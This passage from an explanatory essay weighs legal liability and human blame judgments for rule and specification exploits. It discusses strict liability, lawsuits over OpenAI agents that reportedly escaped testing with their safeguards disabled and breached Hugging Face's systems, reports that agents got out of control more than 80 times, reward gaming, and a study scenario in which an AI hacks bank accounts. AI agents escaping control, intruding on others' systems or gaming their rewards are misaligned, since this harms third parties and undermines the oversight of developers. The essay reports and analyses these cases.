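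Strict liability can also encourage precautions that a court wouldn't know to ask about. Suppose a developer has done everything a judge would expect and still faces a 2% chance of an escape that would cost other people $50 million, an average loss of $1 million. Its engineers know of an obscure safeguard that costs $200,000 and would halve the chance. Under negligence law, the developer has no financial reason to buy it, because it expects to win in court either way. Under strict liability, the safeguard would cut the developer's liability by $500,000 on average, leaving it $300,000 better off after paying for the safeguard.

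This works only if the developer could pay for the harm. Weil would therefore require developers to carry insurance, starting when they use a model internally. For harms too large to insure, he suggests that courts award extra damages after smaller incidents. For example, if one escape in a thousand would cause 100 billion dollars of damage that nobody could pay for, courts could add about 100 million dollars to the award for each of the others, so that developers would pay for the risk while they still had the money. Blycha and colleagues caution that strict liability would discourage companies from using AI agents if they had no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

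Weil wrote the week OpenAI admitted its involvement, a month before the company's report revealed the June and July alerts. Those alerts make a negligence claim look much stronger than he thought it was. But the public learned about them because OpenAI chose to publish them, which supports his point about who has the evidence.

Strict liability would affect that choice too. A developer that has to pay whether or not it was careless has less to lose by publishing its mistakes. But it has more reason to hide that its agents were involved at all, and Hugging Face had not been able to identify the model that attacked it. A law like the one Weil wants would probably also have to require incident reporting.

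Under his proposal, a careful developer and a reckless one would owe the same compensation after the same accident, so people would still have to judge their fault separately.

### The claims against OpenAI in California

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September 2026, in a lawsuit described as a landmark.

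In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Lotz (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of unlawful and unfair business practices and of breaking California's laws on data access and fraud. LASST objects to OpenAI disabling the agents' safeguards and then giving them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. It wants a court order against such practices.

LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the unauthorised access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirmation, which is harder to support than carelessness. OpenAI's responders investigated the June alert and took the server offline in July, which doesn't look like an effort to avoid the truth. Someone may have realised on 7 July that the agents would probably escape again and decided not to ask, but OpenAI's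 report doesn't show that.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a whole community. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

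That reply helps OpenAI less than it might seem. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, so the failing may not be unique to OpenAI. But the more often this happens across the industry, the harder it is for any company to say it couldn't have seen it coming, especially in tests it runs after July 2026.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. Courts can count violations in different ways, but if one counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000. The request that OpenAI give up profits and change its practices is therefore likely to matter much more.

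IBTimes UK noted that when the state filed its suit, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had violated California law. The allegations in both cases were still unproven.

### What a developer may say in its defence

Under a California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, people who develop, modify or use an AI system can't escape liability for harm by arguing that the system caused it autonomously. If the bin-raiding robot were in California, its engineers couldn't defend themselves in court by saying it had acted on its own.

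The law does not affect their other defences. They could dispute causation by offering evidence that foxes emptied the bins, or dispute foreseeability by arguing that nobody could have expected the robot to open a locked garage. They could also point out that another company had altered the robot's software, which might shift some of the liability. A claimant relying on negligence would still have to prove that the engineers were careless.

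If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but OpenAI could still argue that the flaw the agents used was unforeseeable. It could also argue that Hugging Face's users had left passwords and similar credentials exposed online, and that Hugging Face's own systems had weaknesses. Those arguments might reduce what OpenAI owed, but they would be weak defenses against a claim that it should have kept its agents away from other people's systems.

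The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) goes further by making manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products.

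A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people have a right to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a software update the product needs to stay safe, which makes part of the duty to repair legally enforceable.

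Under the directive, a company is liable in full for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if another person's actions contributed. Suppose a company sells a small version of the robot to households, and a vandal uses a flaw in the robot's software to take control of one and make it crush a neighbour's bicycle worth 1,000 euros. The company owes the neighbour the full 1,000 even though the vandal acted freely, but it may try to recover the money from him. A court could reduce the award if the neighbour's own carelessness had contributed to the damage.

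If the robot crushed the bicycle because it had learned that scrap metal earns points, the company couldn't blame the robot as if it were another person, because in law the robot is the product. The company could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that EU countries may restrict. That argument would be hard to make about reward gaming in general, but it might succeed for a truly new kind of failure.

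Hugging Face couldn't use the directive against OpenAI, because only individuals can claim under it. The directive also doesn't cover property that people use only for work, and it doesn't apply to products that aren't yet on the market, such as a research model that a company is still testing in-house.

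## Where judgements of blame go wrong

Residents who hear that a haulier took 80,000 euros from the parks fund will probably decide whom to blame before they see the poster. Psychologists have studied quick judgements like these, mostly by asking people online to read short stories and rate the characters. Their results point to several mistakes that a more careful judge could also make.

### Confusing "against the rules" with "to blame"

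*The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) reports five studies of how people react when an act breaks a law's wording, its purpose or both. In three of them, participants imagined driving or parking in a certain way, then said whether this was legal, whether it violated the law's intention, and whether they should get a ticket.

| What participants imagined doing | Illegal (%) | Against the law's intention (%) | Should get a ticket (%) |
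|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Driving at 57 mph in a 55 mph zone | 75.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Driving at 87 mph in a 55 mph zone | 90.2 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Parking over the line, next to a wall | 87.1 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Parking over the line, into another space | 93.1 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Using a disabled space while disabled, without the right licence plate | 83.3 | 36.7 | 56.7 |
| Using a disabled space with the right plate, while not disabled | 23.3 | 80.0 | 33.3 |

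None of the 81 participants in the speeding study thought they should get a ticket for driving 2 mph over the limit. That might only mean that people forgive small offences. The parking study, with 61 participants, dealt with this by using photographs in which the car was always over the line. Almost everyone accepted a ticket when the car took up part of someone else's space, but only about half did when it took up room next to a wall.

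The disabled parking study, with 60 participants, comes closest to testing a loophole. The rule let anyone with a disabled licence plate use the spaces, so a driver with the plate but no disability followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose. Four fifths of the people who imagined doing this thought they had violated the law's intention, but only a third thought they should get a ticket. Garcia and colleagues stress that someone who read the rule strictly would have expected nobody to favour a ticket. But more people thought a disabled driver without a plate should get one, though that driver had done nothing against the rule's purpose. The percentages are consistent with two groups of 30, in which case the difference is only seven people and may be due to chance.

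If the groups did have 30 people each, 24 people in the group with the plate thought the driver had violated the law's intention, and at least 14 of those 24 rejected a ticket. Those who rejected it may still have thought that he had behaved badly. Garcia and colleagues used the ticket as their measure of culpability, but a ticket is a legal penalty, and people who disapprove of what a driver did can still think it unfair to fine him if he met the published conditions.

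Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, asked people separately whether acts were blameworthy and whether they broke the law. According to *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023), people considered acts that violated only the spirit of a law blameworthy but lawful. They said that acts that violated only the letter broke the law but were not blameworthy.

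A judge who treats these as one question can make two mistakes. She may conclude that the haulier did nothing wrong because he met the terms of the offer. Or she may be angry with him and insist that he must have broken the terms somehow. Lawyers may be more prone to the first mistake, since Hannikainen and colleagues found that legal experts were more likely than other people to disregard their moral views of an act when deciding whether it broke a rule.

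People may also have a practical reason to follow the text. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* describes a two-player game in which people stuck more closely to a rule's literal meaning when they had an incentive to agree with a partner they could not talk to. Two depot clerks on different shifts might do the same, because each can more easily guess how the other will read the word "rubbish" than how he will weigh the council's aims. Following the text helps them treat hauliers consistently, but it does not show whether a haulier who exploits the wording is to blame.

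### Working out the purpose from the result

In another study, Garcia and colleagues asked 122 people about a driver speeding to get home before dark, a speaker who left a $500 fee off a tax return, and an angler who caught eight trout where the limit was six. The more strongly people felt the act violated the law's intention, the more they wanted to punish it. This was true whether they imagined themselves or someone else in the story.

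The last study used a real killing in Georgia. A 72-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease had wandered away from home and knocked on a stranger's door. The homeowner went outside and shot him dead, and a sheriff said the state's "stand-your-ground" law might cover the shooting. Among the 40 people whose answers counted, those who thought the homeowner had violated the law's intention tended to find him more culpable. The correlation was 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match.

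Garcia and colleagues take this as evidence that people judge culpability by a law's purpose. But people's judgements of culpability could also affect what they think the purpose is. The video did not explain what the legislators had wanted, so viewers who were appalled by the shooting may have decided that the law could not have been meant to cover it. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. Garcia and colleagues themselves expect people's politics to affect what they think a disputed law is for.

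Anyone judging the haulier could make this mistake after seeing how much money he took. Evidence from before he arrived is safer, such as the heading on the poster or the minutes of the meeting that approved it. It also helps to imagine a more likeable exploiter, such as a children's hospice, bringing in the same 40,000 kg from private bins. If the judge would then describe the bounty's purpose differently, she is probably inferring that purpose from her feelings about the haulier.

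### Going easy on a clever trick

Children learn early that a loophole can save them from punishment. In the survey by Bridgers and colleagues, parents reported that 60% of 425 children used loopholes or had done so in the past. The children usually started at five or six and did it less from about nine or ten. In a pilot study, 20 children aged four to ten expected a loophole to bring less trouble than open refusal. One child said of the girl with the toys on her bed, "It is doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant."

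The children also found loopholes funnier than open refusal, smiling or laughing at 8 of 20 loophole stories compared with 1 of 20 refusal stories. Some parents said their own children's loopholes had made them laugh, and one felt unable to punish a trick that adults use all the time.

Parece and colleagues tested whether this leniency extends to more serious conduct. They gave 360 adults stories in which someone received an instruction and obeyed it, refused it or found a loophole in it. In one neutral story, Omar is bouncing a basketball in the kitchen. His housemate tells him not to bounce balls there, so he moves to the living room. In one moral story, Finn steals a parcel from a neighbour's porch. When a friend tells him to put it back, he does so and takes a different one.

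Participants rated how much trouble each person would get into, from 0 to 10. In the neutral stories, they rated using a loophole about 1.1 points lower than refusing, and found it funnier. In the moral stories, they rated it only 0.25 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and did not find it especially amusing.

Parece and colleagues conclude that using a loophole in a moral situation is as bad as refusing, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. In a second experiment, 150 people chose which of the two would cause more trouble, and most chose refusing in both neutral and moral stories. The published figures imply that they chose the loophole about 15% of the time in neutral stories and 32% in moral ones.

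Like the earlier ratings of children's loopholes, these scores measure expected trouble, not deserved blame. The stories also differ in how much of the purpose each loophole defeats. Omar's housemate gets a quiet kitchen, while Finn's neighbour is still missing a parcel. That difference seems a better reason than Omar's wit to be lenient towards him.

Anyone assigning blame should therefore be wary of finding an exploit amusing. Edge-sorting and the trick with the Ethereum bots make good stories, and people who tell them tend to admire the ingenuity. But ingenious exploits often take planning, which is evidence that the exploiter knew what he was doing. The haulier's cleverness also doesn't reduce the amount of money the residents lost.

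### Letting one person's state of mind change another's blame

*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments with 480 people each. They used stories in which one person's act leads a second person to cause a death. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a nut into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up to avoid the hot splash and knocks over the table, which kills a man. Other versions changed what the tourist and the businessman each foresaw or intended. Participants rated both people's responsibility from 1 to 7, and the score combined questions about moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation.

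When the tourist merely foresaw that the businessman would jump, the businessman's score did not reliably change. When the tourist intended him to jump, it fell slightly, from 4.93 to 4.53. The largest fall came when both men wanted Cedric dead. The businessman scored 5.42 if the tourist had only used the splash to prompt the killing, but 3.63 if the tourist had used a drug to give the businessman the desire to kill.

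It makes sense to treat the drug differently, because it bypassed the businessman's reasoning. The council's poster didn't bypass the haulier's, and he could have read the offer and driven past. This result is therefore not much of a defence for him, even if the council should have realised that the offer would tempt people.

The smaller change is harder to justify. The businessman faces the same hot coffee and makes the same choice whether the tourist wants him to jump or only expects it. If a councillor secretly hoped someone would empty the fund, a haulier who knew nothing about this would be just as much to blame.

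In the same experiment, the businessman's intention also affected how much people blamed the tourist, who wanted only to fluster him and had no idea that anyone would die. People's average agreement that the tourist deserved blame was 5.45 when the businessman foresaw the death without intending it and 4.78 when he intended to kill, although the tourist did and knew the same things in both cases. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that someone who intends a result would find another way to bring it about, so the other person's act seems to matter less. That could be a reason to say that the tourist's act made less difference to whether Cedric died, but the tourist was no more careful.

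People who judge loophole cases are likely to repeat this mistake. The worse the haulier looks, the less they notice the council's careless drafting, and a company that suffers an outrageous exploit may escape criticism for a gap it should have closed. One precaution is to write down a view of the council's conduct before reading about the haulier's motives.

### Finding intention in a bad outcome

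In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues compared how much blame people assign to those who make decisions and those who carry them out. They told 144 participants about an oil spill like the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. One company made the decisions about installing the rig, a second installed it and a third owned it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the decider an average blame rating of 79, the installer 61 and the owner 46.

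People may have blamed the deciding company because it also failed to trigger a safety mechanism that could have prevented the spill. The finding therefore may not support blaming whoever made the rule more than whoever acted on it. It is not enough evidence for a judge to assume that the most senior decision-maker is always the most to blame.

The answers about intention are more worrying, because the explosion was an accident and nothing in the story suggests that any of the companies wanted it. Participants still gave the deciding company an average of 51 out of 100 for how far it had intended to affect the environment, and even the owner scored 35.

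A later experiment with 164 people adapted the philosopher Joshua Knobe's well-known story about a company chairman who cares only about profit. The chairman approves a programme that will also either harm or help the environment, and a vice-president carries it out. The chairman's average score for responsibility, which combined intention with blame or praise, was 73 when the programme harmed the environment and 29 when it helped. The vice-president's scores were much closer together, at 64 and 54.

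We can reasonably blame someone for not caring about harm without praising him for not caring about a benefit. It is much less clear why a harmful side effect should seem more intentional than a helpful one. People who learn that the council's poster cost 80,000 euros may similarly suspect that somebody left the gap on purpose, but they would not think the council had planned it if the same wording had accidentally led to cleaner streets. An accusation that a drafter left a gap deliberately needs evidence beyond the harm itself, such as the councillor's call to his brother-in-law.

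Gantman and colleagues also asked participants to divide 100% of the blame for the oil spill. The decider received 44%, the installer 32% and the owner 22%. The separate ratings total 186, and scaled down to 100 they are about 42, 33 and 25, so people seem to have kept roughly the same proportions. But a form that requires a total of 100% builds in the pie fallacy, so a judge should not rely on it alone.

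### Blaming the machine because it did the damage

In 2021 the philosophers Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart asked people about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. Participants were willing to blame the system, particularly if they thought it knew about the risk. The results also suggested that people shifted more blame from the user to the system when the system was more sophisticated.

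*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that is closer to specification gaming. In its scenario, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 on average and the user's at 45. A fifth of them mentioned the system's autonomy when explaining their answers.

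These scores may reflect causation more than fault. The AI scored 80.4 for causing the harm and the user scored 42.2, almost the same as their scores for blame. Participants may have used "blame" to mean little more than "cause", as people do when they blame a storm for a power cut.

Murray and Lombrozo found something similar with animals, objects and robots, which nobody seriously considers moral agents. In some versions of their stories, both causes of the death were of this kind, such as a pigeon that drops a nut and a dog that jumps up. The average agreement that the first cause deserved blame was 3.62, not far below the neutral point of 4. It was only 2.70 when the second cause was a human who meant to kill, so people apparently blamed the first cause more when there was no murderer.

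If people will partly blame a pigeon, their willingness to blame the bin-raiding robot is poor evidence that the robot meets the conditions for blame. Blaming the robot could also distract them from its engineers. The scenario in the experiment about the hacked bank accounts included only the AI and its user, so participants had no developer to rate. A newspaper poll that asked residents to choose between "the robot" and "the city" would also leave out a company that had supplied a badly tested reward.

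*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, uses a more helpful set of questions. Jurors consider whether the victim, the user and the deployer of an AI system each contributed to the harm, and whether they did so intentionally. They then consider whether each should have prevented the harm because of a role, a promise or an earlier warning, and whether each could have prevented it with reasonable effort. If the robot's engineers had ignored reports of missing rubbish, the last two questions would count against them, even though they did not handle the bins themselves.

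### An experiment that would vary both faults

None of the experiments described here varies both how carefully someone wrote a rule and how much the exploiter knew about its purpose. Garcia and colleagues left the actor's own intention for future research. Murray and Lombrozo varied the intentions of two people, neither of whom had written a rule.

Such an experiment could use four versions of the rubbish bounty story. In two, the council tests the wording with local hauliers and takes legal advice, but misses the gap. In the other two, it prints the first draft without reading it. In one version of each pair, the haulier sees the heading "Help us clean our parks" and understands it; in the other, he sees only the price in a newspaper listing. The poster, the 40,000 kg and the loss of 80,000 euros are the same in all four versions.

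The haulier must know nothing about how the council wrote the offer, because if he knew the council had been careless, that could be a good reason to blame him less.

Participants would rate each party's blame from 0 to 100, then say who should bear the loss. Some would rate only the council or only the haulier, since asking about both may encourage people to compare them. If people judge each party on its own conduct, a careless council should get a higher rating than a careful one, but the haulier's rating should stay the same. If his average rating were 70 when the council was careful and 55 when it was careless, people would be blaming him 15 points less because of something he neither did nor knew about.

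Blame ratings vary a lot from person to person. If their standard deviation, a measure of this spread, were 25 points, researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The groups in the disabled parking study were less than a third of that size.

### What popular opinion can show about desert

Experiments can establish some of the facts that blame depends on. If researchers showed the poster to 200 people and 180 understood it to mean litter from parks, the haulier would struggle to claim that he honestly read it differently. If 150 of them noticed within five minutes that someone could use private bins, the council could hardly say that nobody would have thought of it. The researchers would have to avoid hinting that there was a gap to find.

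Experiments can also reveal inconsistency. Someone who learns that she blamed the tourist less because of the businessman's secret intention may decide that this was a mistake. But she needs an argument, not just the experimental result, to settle whether the intention should matter, and she might find one that defends her first reaction.

A majority can't settle what someone deserves either, as the public disapproval of the publishers in the Knuller case shows. Gantman and colleagues likewise warn readers not to treat their results as a guide to how we should blame people who decide and people who carry out decisions.

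Most participants in these studies were Americans who spent a few minutes on a story that told them what everyone knew and intended. People judging a real haulier have to work out those facts from delivery notes and phone calls, and they can question him. A panel of residents who spent a day hearing from him and the council might reach a different view from people who rated the same story online. The panel's view would deserve more weight because of what the residents had heard, but it could still be wrong.
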